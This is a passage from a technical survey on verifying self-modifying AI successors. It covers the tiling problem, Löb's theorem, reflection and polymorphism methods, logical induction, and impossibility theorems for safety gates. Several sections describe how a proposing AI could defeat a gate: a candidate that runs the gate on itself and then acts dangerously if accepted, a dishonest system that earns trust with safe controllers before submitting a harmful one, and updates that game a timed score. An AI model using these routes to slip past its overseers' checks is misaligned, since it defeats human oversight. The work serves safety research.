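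In this case, the designers can easily fix the problem by telling the machine to treat "the theory proves A" as permission to act, just as it treats A itself. They can add this rule because they trust the theory, so the machine does not have to prove that the theory is trustworthy.

The remedy does not cover every case. Suppose the machine may act only if it proves that there will be no blackout at any time step. Even if it proves that, for each n, the theory proves "there is no blackout at step n", it still could not conclude that there is no blackout at any step. Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can always allow this inference, using an argument about proofs of 0 = 1. If a number g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, the theory can prove this by a finite check. If g does encode one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including that g does not encode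 one. This reasoning can be carried out within the theory, so the theory proves that, for every g, it proves "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". If the inference were always allowed, the theory would then prove that no number encodes such a proof, and so prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

Delegating action is harder still. The first agent must affirm in advance every judgement that the second agent might make, instead of accepting a particular one, and this makes Löb's theorem an obstacle again. Weaver remarks that the problem eases if the second agent may only think and not act, since it then becomes a theorem-proving assistant whose conclusions the first agent can handle one at a time. For a machine that modifies itself, this might mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. Weaver also constructs a way for successors to act, but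 it relies on reasoning he admits is nonstandard.

A gate that accepts proof certificates already puts the proposer in the assistant's position. If the grid agent has to send every new controller back to the gate, no step requires a proof in T that T's theorems are true, because the operator relies on her own belief that they are. But checking each controller takes six hours, which could be far too long if a storm has just brought down a major line. That delay is a practical reason to let the agent install controllers directly, and the tiling problem returns if the agent's own proofs are the only assurance that those controllers are safe.

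### The Gödel machine's proof searcher

The Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher, and Schmidhuber held that a proof about the first rewrite covers every later one. Fallenstein and Soares reply that the machine generally cannot produce such a proof if the later rewrites also depend on proofs in the same theory. To approve a new Gödel machine, the old one would have to prove that their shared theory is consistent, which the theory itself cannot prove. The old machine could choose a successor with a weaker theory, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

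Fallenstein and Soares find a similar difficulty when the machine compares other options with keeping its current code. If it keeps that code, it will go on using a proof searcher whose consistency it cannot prove. An inconsistent searcher could prove that any rewrite is useful, so it might approve the best one by luck. They conclude that, because the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any other option is strictly better than keeping its current code.

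This seems too strong as a general claim. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine does best by repeating one simple action and loses reward every moment it spends on anything else. It can therefore prove that switching at once is better, whatever its searcher might have found later. But that machine no longer needs its proof searcher, so the rewrites that most easily avoid the objection are those whose result no longer acts on proofs.

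The objection also affects Schmidhuber's suggestion that it may be easy to justify doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The machine can prove that the faster subroutine gives the same answers. But the benefit of a faster searcher is that the machine finds and carries out later rewrites sooner. To count this as a gain, the machine has to show that rewrites it has proved useful really are useful, and it lacks that premise. Schmidhuber's theorem that every rewrite the machine makes is optimal by its own standards can still be true, but the machine may find very few rewrites to make.

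### "Just require a proof"

Some researchers, including Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, doubted that any of this mattered for real AI systems. Steinhardt questioned why anyone would approach the problem through mathematical logic.

MIRI's reason was that small risks add up. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, no self-modification should add an independent chance of catastrophe. Tests leave such a chance every time, whereas a proof is as reliable as its axioms, however many proofs an agent relies on. In MIRI's interview, Fallenstein says an AI system would have a 99% probability of keeping its goals through billions of rewrites if the risk per rewrite were below one in 100 billion. Over one billion rewrites, the total risk would then be at most 1%.

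Steinhardt suggested instead using martingales, a kind of random process whose failures can be correlated. They can bound the chance of failure over very long periods, even when something random happens at every step. Fallenstein answered that this would allow somewhat larger risks on some rewrites, but that most would still need extreme confidence. She argued that experiments couldn't provide that confidence, because the designers need to know how the system will behave once it is far more capable than anything they can simulate.

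The two continued the argument on the forum LessWrong. Steinhardt pointed out that an AI system can choose modifications that are easy to verify. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, list every move between groups that might be possible, and check the resulting diagram. More generally, he proposed that the designers could require every modification to come with a proof that it is safe. This would rule out some safe modifications that have no proof, but he did not think that was a serious restriction.

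Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work starts from this requirement. The complaint was that the rule seems to exclude modifications the designers particularly want, those that produce another system with the same rule, not that some safe modifications lack proofs. She also noticed that Steinhardt's confidence in his proposal depended on the premise that a modification with a safety proof is safe. He could use that premise to assess the first system, but that system could not use it to assess the next.

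She asked him to imagine a chain of a million AI systems, each of which designs the next. The people who build the first system cannot inspect the millionth, which may use principles they don't understand. They can only argue that each system builds nothing but safe systems, so that safety passes down the chain. The first system is not smart enough to inspect the millionth either, so it needs the same argument.

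Steinhardt remained sceptical and asked for concrete examples. He said his experience with AI and program verification suggested the obstacle would not matter much, and he found it hard to believe that human reasoning runs into it. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not, but doubted that it could ever justify enough confidence for billions of rewrites. She conceded that her only examples were toy models, since nobody could yet write down a real general AI that rewrites itself.

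Fallenstein was right that requiring a proof for each modification does not tell the system how to prove that a successor with the same requirement is safe. Recent progress, however, supports Steinhardt on how often a gate will face this case. In the interview, Fallenstein expected future AI systems to prove theorems about all their own components, although her interviewer doubted that formal verification could scale that far. AI systems can now write proofs millions of lines long, which makes her expectation much more plausible. But the more a system can prove directly about what its successor will do, the less often it has to rely on the successor's own proofs.

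### The feature that triggers the problem

A successor can be an AI system, be smarter than the gate's designers and be able to modify itself without triggering the tiling problem. A trained controller with fixed weights may be very hard to verify, but if it doesn't search for proofs, the gate doesn't have to show that the controller's proofs are sound. The same is true of an agent that sends every new controller back to the gate, or one that acts only after computing a fixed condition that the gate has already proved safe. An exact copy of the gate's decision procedure does trigger the problem if it is allowed to act without further approval and the gate has no other way to bound its actions.

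The tiling problem returns when the successor will later act on its own proofs, in a theory at least as strong as the gate's, and the gate can show those actions to be safe only by assuming that whatever the successor proves is true.

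## The view that trust in successors can be proved in a weaker form

By the tiling argument, a parent cannot prove in T that everything T proves is true. Several researchers accept this and look for a weaker premise that the parent can prove, or at least believe, and that still justifies switching on the successor. If they succeed, the grid operator could approve an agent that installs its own controllers without having to give each generation a weaker theory than the last.

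### Counting down inside one theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper describes a way to keep the same theory for every generation, which they call parametric polymorphism. They add to T a new symbol κ, which stands for a natural number that the theory leaves unspecified. The enlarged theory, T_κ, has an extra axiom for every statement φ(κ):

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

T_κ can therefore rely on its own theorems, but only after lowering κ by one. Suppose the parent and the successor both take an action only if T_κ proves that the action leads to no blackout within κ steps. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. If κ is larger, the extra axiom implies that whatever the successor does is safe for κ − 1 steps. Switching the successor on takes one further step, which the parent can examine directly, so switching it on is safe for κ steps. The successor can later reason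 the same way about its own successor.

Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because T_κ proves "if T_κ proves A, then A" only on the condition that κ is above 0, which it never proves. Someone who believes T can also conclude, by reasoning outside T_κ, that the theorems of T_κ hold for every value of κ. For κ = 0 the extra axioms are trivially true. For κ = 1 they require only that the theorems hold for κ = 0, and so on upwards.

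A proof that covers every value of κ rules out a blackout after any finite number of steps, which is all the grid operator wants. The method is less suited to goals without a deadline, such as getting a button pressed eventually, because there is no fixed number of steps to count down from. Agents also reach slightly weaker conclusions when they rely on each other's results. An agent that knows only that another has proved φ(κ) can conclude φ(κ − 1), but must check the proof itself to conclude φ(κ).

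### The same idea in a theorem prover

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related method called model polymorphism. They used HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version.

The easy solution is to keep the replacement mechanism fixed. The system installs a new version only if there is a proof that the version is safe until the next replacement and the code that handles replacements, including the proof checker, stays the same. The designers then have to establish only once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. This may be enough for many real gates. Fallenstein and Kumar also want to allow versions with new replacement mechanisms, which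 means the proof about a version has to cover everything that version might install.

For this, Fallenstein and Kumar use a copy of HOL inside HOL. In earlier work, Kumar and others had proved that any statement the inner copy proves is true in all of its models, the mathematical structures that satisfy its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar construct a model that mirrors the outer logic, so that a statement true in the model is also true outside it. Together, these results give the reflection principle that if the inner copy proves φ, then φ. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the outer logic needs some assumption that the inner copy lacks. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach by combining smaller sets or taking all their subsets.

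To apply the principle repeatedly, they count these cardinals. The operating system may install version v only if the inner copy proves:

for every t, if there are t such cardinals, one above another, then v and its successors behave safely for t updates.

Fallenstein and Kumar show that, given such a proof, v really is safe for t updates if there are t + 1 of these cardinals. Each use of the principle therefore uses up one cardinal. But to be safe for t + 1 updates, the current system only needs a next version that is safe for t. This offsets the lost cardinal, so every version can meet the same requirement as its predecessor, and the sequence can continue indefinitely.

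This still requires assuming at the start that, for every t, t such cardinals exist. It is enough to assume that a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is a stronger assumption but, as Fallenstein and Kumar point out, not an uncommon one in set theory. The assumption becomes part of the trusted base, but it seems a small risk compared with relying on a world model to predict when people will charge their cars.

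Fallenstein and Kumar automated the proofs of the reflection principles but left the self-modifying system itself to future work. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that they ran into difficulties that were not obvious from the earlier theory, mainly because of how HOL handles statements about arbitrary types. For example, if a statement mentions the type that stands for the large cardinal, the software produces the impossible assumption that this type is smaller than itself. Their next goal was to build toy models of agents in HOL.

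A small self-modifying system of a related kind now exists. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) whose rules a running program can change only with a proof that Lean's checker accepts. The proof must show that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that it adds new behaviour without changing existing behaviour. One accepted change lets a number be applied as if it were a function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A program can also change the gate's acceptance policy, but only through another gate one level up.

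Amin's gate doesn't need a reflection principle for the changes it accepts, because each proof is about what a change does rather than what a later reasoner will conclude. She lists the proof theory of repeated reflection as an open question. Her guarantee is also about the meaning of programs, which is much easier to specify than the safety of a power grid.

Polymorphism comes closest to what a gate needs, because "safe" in the reflection principle can be the gate's own inequality. But the risks of successive versions still add up. If every controller has a proof that it causes a blackout with probability at most one in ten thousand, and the agent installs twelve in a year, the proofs together guarantee only that the total probability is at most twelve in ten thousand. The requirement should therefore include a risk budget. A version that has a remaining budget r and adds a risk of at most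 q could install a successor only with a proof that the successor and everything after it add at most r − q. The total would then stay within r for every member of the world model. Fallenstein and Kumar's example has no probabilities, but their automation works for any safety property of the right form, and v could include the remaining budget.

### Proofs of limited length

Another way to weaken the premise is to trust only short proofs. Write □ₙA for "T proves A in at most n symbols". For any particular A and n, T proves □ₙA → A. If some string of at most n symbols is a proof of A, then T proves A and hence the implication. If none is, T can prove that □ₙA is false by a case-by-case check of the finitely many such strings, and the implication follows trivially.

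The same reasoning covers all actions together. Only finitely many actions have a safety proof of at most n symbols, and T proves each of them safe. So T can prove that an agent limited to such proofs will never take an unsafe action. But with an alphabet of 64 symbols there are about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ strings of 1,000 symbols, and a parent that had gone through them would already have found every action its successor could ever be allowed to take. If every generation had the same limit on proof length, this proof would exceed it.

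A designer might hope for a short, general proof that covers every limit at once. Critch (2016), a mathematician then at MIRI, ruled out most proofs of this kind with a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Let p[k] be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that depends on k. The theorem has two hypotheses:

- f is computable and grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Here E(m) is a bound on how many symbols T needs to prove that a given proof of length m exists.
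- T proves that □_{f(k)} p[k] → p[k] for every k above some number k₁.

Then T proves p[k] for every k above some number k₂. The logarithm appears because k has about log k digits, so turning a general proof about all k into a proof about one particular k adds only about log k symbols. For large k, the proofs used in Löb's argument therefore all fit within the limit.

For ordinary proof systems, E grows no faster than a polynomial, so the limit f(k) = k meets the first hypothesis. Let p[k] be "0 = 1" for every k. For any single k, T can prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1 with k symbols or fewer. If T proved this for all k in one theorem, it would also prove 0 = 1.

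*A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) applies the result to formal verification software and theorem provers. The theorem rules out a uniform argument that would justify a gate at any size limit, but it doesn't forbid a proof that a particular gate is trustworthy, such as one that accepts certificates of up to ten million symbols. This is because both the hypothesis and the conclusion concern all sufficiently large k. Ten million may also be below k₂. The designer therefore has to find a proof for her own limit, and the exhaustive one is far too long.

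Critch also uses the theorem constructively, applying it to FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies meet, a short enough proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so the theorem's second hypothesis holds. It follows that they cooperate if the limit is large enough. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness".

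FairBot is a warning to gate designers. If a specification counted an output as safe whenever the gate had a proof that it was safe, the gate could prove □A → A for every claim A that an output is safe. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every output safe.

### Logics that give up an axiom

Löb's theorem depends on a few conditions, so one could also choose a logic in which one of them fails. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* presents two such logics of knowledge and belief, a "Reasonable" and a "Supported" one. The paper also considers whether an agent could instead do without the axiom that whatever it knows is true. The agent would then accept the truth of each thing it actually knows, but not the general principle. The paper leaves this option for future work because it conflicts with what philosophers have long meant by knowledge. Among the theorem's conditions, necessitation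 and axiom K belong to every standard logic of this type, and forbidding self-reference would make the logic too weak to model a humanlike reasoner. The remaining condition to drop is axiom 4, by which an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it.

Giving up axiom 4 doesn't help a gate whose □ means "T proves", though it is plausible for people, who often know things without realising it. To make axiom 4 fail for such a gate, a designer would need either a theory too weak to prove that its own checker accepts a given proof, or a kind of knowledge other than proof. If she chose the second, she would have to explain why that knowledge justifies letting an output take effect.

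### Confidence in place of proof

A parent could also settle for being very confident in its successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Löb's proof needs axiom K, under which a reasoner that believes both A and A → B also believes B. The axiom can fail if believing a statement means giving it a probability of at least 90%. A reasoner could give A and A → B 90% each but give B only 80%, because either belief could be mistaken. But Armstrong did not prove that such a reasoner would trust its successors.

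Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, prove something closer to that. They study reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that computes its trades efficiently can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. They show that a program can be a logical inductor, although theirs is very inefficient.

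A logical inductor comes to trust the theory whose theorems it learns from. If the theory is consistent, then for any computable f, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the theory yielding a contradiction within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows. By Critch's theorem, no consistent theory of the usual kind can prove that it is free of such contradictions for all n, but the inductor can assign them a low probability without a proof.

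The inductor also trusts its own future beliefs, though this is harder to state correctly. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full paper by the same five researchers, shows that an inductor's current expectations match what it predicts its later expectations will be. This isn't enough for trust, because a reasoner could give φ a probability of 50% while being sure that its later self will discover whether φ is true and then believe the opposite. Its expected later probability would still be 50%.

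A better condition is that, on learning that it will later give φ a probability above p, the reasoner gives φ at least p now. No sensible reasoner meets this condition for every statement. Let φ be "my later probability for this sentence will be below p". On learning that the later probability will be above p, the reasoner knows that φ is false. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by blurring what the reasoner learns. Let w be 1 if the later probability is clearly above p, 0 if it is not above p, and something in between over a narrow range. They prove that

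E(φ and w) ≥ p · E(w), apart from a shortfall that vanishes over time,

where E is the inductor's expectation today, and "φ and w" counts as w if φ is true and as 0 otherwise. The statements, the thresholds and the widths of the narrow range must all come from efficient programs.

The shortfall is a serious problem for a gate. Suppose φ is "this controller is safe for a year", p is 0.9999, and the inductor gives a 50% chance that it will later be that confident in φ. If the shortfall is 0.01, the inductor's current probability that the controller is safe, given that later confidence, may be as low as about 98%. The resulting 2% risk is 200 times the operator's limit of 0.01%. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor, and Demski and colleagues note that an inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything".

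An untrusted proposer makes this worse. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to begin trusting the rest. Ramanujan was not trying to deceive Hardy, but a dishonest AI system could supply a thousand safe controllers and then a dangerous one. Trusting the dangerous one would be a mistake, and the definition of a logical inductor permits any finite number of these.

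The inductor's probability measures confidence in a statement, while ε in the gate's inequality limits the chance of harm under each possible dynamics m. The gate could use the inductor to estimate the probability that P_m(harm | a) ≤ ε holds for every m in M. If the estimate is 99.99% and well calibrated, the total risk is at most ε plus one in ten thousand, provided that the world model is right. But the available theorems ensure good calibration only in the long run. Logical induction therefore belongs with the weakest guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues allow, which are estimates that become exact as computation increases.

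### Agents that have no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues define tiling in terms of an agent's preferences. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other agent when given the chance. An agent's properties tile if the agent trusts its future self in this sense.

Their most informative result concerns a version of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An agent that follows it asks which action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. For each observation, it chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its original beliefs. The theorem is that such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself, under five assumptions:

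- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot make that response a further self-modification.
- Modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as only pretending to, if it would give the new response anyway.
- When the agent considers two choices together, it expects "whatever turns out to be the best second choice" to be worth at least as much as the best pair of specific actions.
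- The agent is certain that the response it would choose for one observation alone is also the best one in combination with its other choice.
- The agent knows that it will make its later choices by this same rule.

The proof starts from the second assumption, under which a self-modification is worth as much as some pair of ordinary responses. No pair is worth more than the best pair, and by the remaining assumptions the agent expects to do as well as the best pair if it leaves its later self unchanged. The agent needs to know how its later self will choose, but not what it will do, so the result is consistent with the principle that a parent can't predict a smarter successor in detail.

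Demski and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proof, and compare its third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also requires the agent to reason about its own expectations inside other expectations, in a form that no practical system can manage. They would like to replace these idealised beliefs with those of a logical inductor, but an inductor's earliest beliefs are its worst, and updateless agents rely on their earliest beliefs. They suggest several repairs but expect even the improved theorems to be "woefully unrealistic".

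The theorem also holds for any utility function, so an agent that wanted blackouts would have no more reason to modify itself than a safe agent would. The grid operator would first have to prove that the original agent was safe, and the theorem might then give her a reason to expect it to remain so. But the theorem shows only that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. If the agent is indifferent between keeping a safeguard and removing it, it could still remove it.

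## The view that no automatic gate can judge every proposed change

*The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Moser and four co-authors at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that no automatic gate can give the right answer on every change an AI system might propose. The argument concerns what any program can decide about other programs, whatever theory either of them uses, whereas polymorphism, bounded proofs and logical induction concern what a parent can conclude about its successor's reasoning. Moser and colleagues have formalised the paper's main theorems in Lean.

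### A candidate that does the opposite

In the model, an AI system is a program p, and a proposed update is another program q that would replace it. The gate V reads both programs and always halts, outputting 1 to accept the update or 0 to reject it. A score J measures how good a program is. To keep the proof simple, J(p) is 1 if p halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise J(p) is 0, including when p runs forever. The update is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

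Theorem 1 of the paper is that no gate of this kind is both sound and complete. The proof constructs a candidate that the gate must get wrong:

1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0.
2. Let q be a program that, given the input 0, computes V(p, q). It outputs 0 if the result is "accept" and 1 if the result is "reject".
3. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement, so V is not sound.
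4. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

In step 2, q has to run the gate on its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, shows that a program can be written to do this. A simpler example is a program that prints its own source code. Because V always halts, q always halts too.

The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as at least two programs have different scores that can be ranked. So "safe" can replace "better" in the proof. The grid operator might receive an agent that runs her gate on itself, disconnects every power station if the gate accepts it, and manages the grid well otherwise. If she rejects this agent, it never runs, so its good behaviour is only hypothetical.

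Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from 1953. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same limit on judging successors directly from Rice's theorem. The explicit construction also shows that no automatic gate can do the easier task of picking one improvement from a list whenever the list contains one, even if the gate can read the code that generates the list. The list can contain a program that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if it doesn't, followed by endless copies of p.

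### Random and hidden gates

A gate that uses random coin flips is subject to the same limit. Suppose such a gate always halts and is wrong about any given candidate with probability at most one third. A deterministic program could simulate the gate on every possible sequence of coin flips, of which there are finitely many, and compute the exact probability that the gate accepts. If the program accepted whenever this probability was at least one half, it would be a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

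Hiding the gate's code gives some protection, because a proposer that doesn't know the code cannot write q. But q still exists, so the gate isn't both sound and complete. The protection also wears off, since each verdict helps the proposer predict the next one. A gate that changes its behaviour as it learns has the same weakness, because each state it can reach has a candidate that defeats it.

### What a time limit restores

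The proof depends on programs having no time limit. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be sound and find an improvement whenever one is available if it tests at most B candidates, runs each for at most T steps, and has a maximum time for generating each one. The gate runs every candidate for up to T steps and returns the first that scores higher than the current program. The score is now J_T, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within T steps.

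The awkward candidate fails under this limit because the gate takes more than T steps to do all this. A candidate that runs the gate on itself runs out of time before it gets the verdict, so it scores 0 and is no improvement. The limit can vary from case to case, provided the gate can compute it in advance.

An agent that the grid operator approves for one year could fall within this regime. For systems that interact with an environment, the result requires the agent to have finitely many possible actions and observations and a limit on computation at each step. The environment's probabilities and rewards must also be computable fractions. The gate can then, in principle, check every sequence of events that could occur during the year. But even with only two possible observations at each four-second step, the number of sequences has more than two million digits, so the operator still needs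 a single proof that covers them all.

A cleverer gate cannot always avoid running the program either. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers gates that must decide whether a program performs a forbidden action within T steps. On an ordinary model of a computer, a gate that is right about every program must spend roughly T steps on some of them. The proof uses a program that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate predicts, so any verdict that comes early enough for the program to act on it is wrong. Pérez-Acle tested eight gates on such programs. The gate that ran each program for the full time was always right, while the other seven, which were faster, were always wrong.

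### Better scores, worse systems

A gate that is perfect by its timed score can still approve a long series of harmful updates. Moser and colleagues construct an example with n = 2k tasks, in which the true score counts every task the program eventually solves and the timed score counts only those it solves within a time limit. The starting program solves all the tasks, but none within the limit. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task but causes it to fail another. With k = 5 (ten tasks), the scores change as follows.

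| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For any k, the program starts with a timed score of 0 and a true score of 2k, and after k updates both scores equal k. No program in the series refers to itself or is designed to deceive the gate. The true score falls because the updates lose answers that arrive too late for the gate to count.

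If late answers are worthless, as they often are when balancing a power grid, the timed score is the right one. But the operator's world model has a similar blind spot in the demand patterns it omits, and each new controller could move more of the risk into those patterns while still meeting her bound. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss in their example. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

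### Four related theorems

Theorem 1 applies to a gate that receives only programs, but many gates in this field also receive certificates. In the example above, if p is known to output 0, anyone can certify a true improvement q by stating how many steps q takes to output 1. The gate can then check this by running q for that many steps. Safety is harder to certify because it usually means that something never happens, and running a program for a finite time cannot show that.

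Pérez-Acle assumes that programs can express any computation and run without limit, that the safety rule depends only on visible behaviour, and that a terminating program can check the evidence for each approval. Under these assumptions, any gate that approves every program that never performs a forbidden action must also approve one that does. His example is a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a certificate of its safety would prove the conjecture.

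He also shows that a safe program that a sound gate fails to approve need not be much longer than the gate's verifier. One such program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the gate is sound, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and is safe. For four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, this program was less than 950 characters longer than the verifier.

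In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) study a guardrail placed between a language model and the computer that runs its programs. They count a program as dangerous if it computes the same function as a known dangerous one. If time and memory are unlimited, no guardrail that always halts can block all these programs and nothing else. The agent's safety becomes decidable if there are limits on its memory, the numbers it handles and the running time of its tools, and if an algorithm can decide which programs are on the list of dangerous ones. Even then, safety can be very hard to establish. Suppose an agent remembers its last 20 entries, each with one of ten values. A verifier that can only query such agents, and must be right about all of them, needs more than 10²⁰ queries in the worst case. Reading the agent's code may help in particular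 cases, but Franco and Gershenson show that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, so no method is fast in every case unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

The theorem closest to the grid agent's situation is about whether a system stays safe when it modifies itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) assumes a computable rule that turns each program into its next version. What the new version computes depends only on what the old one computed. The theorem also assumes that a program that never answers anything is unsafe and stays unsafe, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the modification leaves its status as safe or unsafe unchanged.

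This doesn't imply his conclusion that, even when a system is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether its next version will be. In his example, "safe" means that a program answers every input, and the modification removes all its answers except the one to input 0. The modified program is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is right about every system known to be safe. The undecidable question is whether the current program is safe. Under some other modifications, the next version's safety is undecidable, but his assumptions don't guarantee this.

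Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, also claims more than he proves. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hasan assumes a sound theory whose proofs a program can list. He proves that, for large enough n, the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "this case complies with the policy and has complexity above n". If it could, a program shorter than n could search for the first such proof and print the case it mentions, contradicting the proven statement that the case's complexity is above n.

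Hasan concludes that a fixed verifier must miss some compliant cases of high complexity. But the limit is on proving that the complexity is high, and a gate only has to prove compliance. If a car must brake when its sensor reports an obstacle within ten metres, a verifier can check the distance and the brake command however complex the accompanying camera image is. Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof instead, but if his conclusion were right, this wouldn't avoid the problem, because each proof would also be in some fixed theory.

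### Do the rejected changes matter?

The valid theorems rule out gates that are both sound and complete, but they allow sound gates that reject some safe changes. Moser and colleagues give the example of a gate that, like the Gödel machine, accepts an update only with a proof that it is an improvement. In their model, this gate misses infinitely many real improvements, but that result shows little about how much is lost by missing them.

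Rejecting the programs used in the proofs loses little. The candidate q in Theorem 1 is an improvement only because it would output 1 if the gate rejected it, and anyone who wants that output can submit a program that prints 1. Similarly, when the forbidden action is easy to recognise, a designer can make any safe program easy to certify by adding a guard that blocks the action. A safe program never attempts the action, so the guard doesn't change its behaviour. Certification becomes difficult again when harm is hard to recognise in time. A guard can block a command to unlock a vault, but to prevent a blackout it may have to recognise a dangerous command minutes before the power fails.

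Random programs are also rarely hard for a gate to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million, of which about 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Running each program for eight steps missed up to 30% of these unsafe programs, depending on their length, but running it for 128 steps missed none. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". Random strings of instructions don't represent AI systems well, and an untrusted proposer may well write adversarial programs, but a sound gate would reject them.

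Linux provides better evidence of what happens when a gate rejects safe changes. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, lets users load small programs in a format called eBPF, and a verifier rejects any program it cannot prove safe. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers of popular projects made because of the verifier. In all 72 cases, the original program was safe. The most common fix, used in 27 cases, was to break up a large program that exceeded the verifier's internal limits, and one project had to split its code into seven programs. These developers got their programs accepted, but with extra work. The sample includes only completed changes, so it doesn't show how many other developers gave up.

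These rejections came from defective or overcautious checks, not from undecidability, so a better verifier could have avoided them. Certificates are one way to accept more safe programs, but they add code that can itself be wrong. *Keel* reports 13 bugs in a checker designed to let the kernel accept safety proofs that its verifier couldn't find. The researchers could use forged certificates to make the kernel accept arbitrary unsafe programs. This risk outweighs the benefit of accepting more safe programs, because developers can usually rewrite a rejected program, while one unsafe program in the kernel can compromise the whole machine.

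For AI successors, the useful changes that a gate rejects will probably be ones that work well in experiments but that nobody knows how to prove safe, such as a better way of training a large network. A proof may exist but be too long to find, or the change's safety may depend on facts missing from the world model. The impossibility theorems don't show how common these cases are. A capable proposer can also make them rarer by designing changes that are easy to prove safe, much as the Linux developers rewrote their programs so that the verifier would accept them.

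### How this limit differs from the tiling problem

The tiling problem comes from limits on what a theory can prove about itself, and it can block one particular successor, such as an exact copy of the parent. Theorem 1 shows that no single gate can judge every program correctly, whatever theory the gate uses and even if it uses none. For any particular safe program, the theorem still allows a gate that approves it.

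The remedies also differ. A stronger theory solves the tiling problem for a limited number of generations. It also lets a gate accept more safe programs, but no sound theory whose proofs a program can check is strong enough to certify them all. An operator who trusts the gate's theory can approve a copy of the gate on that basis, but she can't determine from that trust whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

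Both limits apply to the program that searches for a certificate of its own safety. An operator who believes that her gate is sound can conclude that the program is safe, because a sound gate has no certificate for it. The same argument does not work within the gate's theory T, because T would have to prove that its own theorems about safety are true. A stronger theory that assumes the truth of those theorems as an axiom can certify the program. But a gate that used the stronger theory would fail to certify a new program that searched for certificates in that theory.

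### Holding the top level fixed

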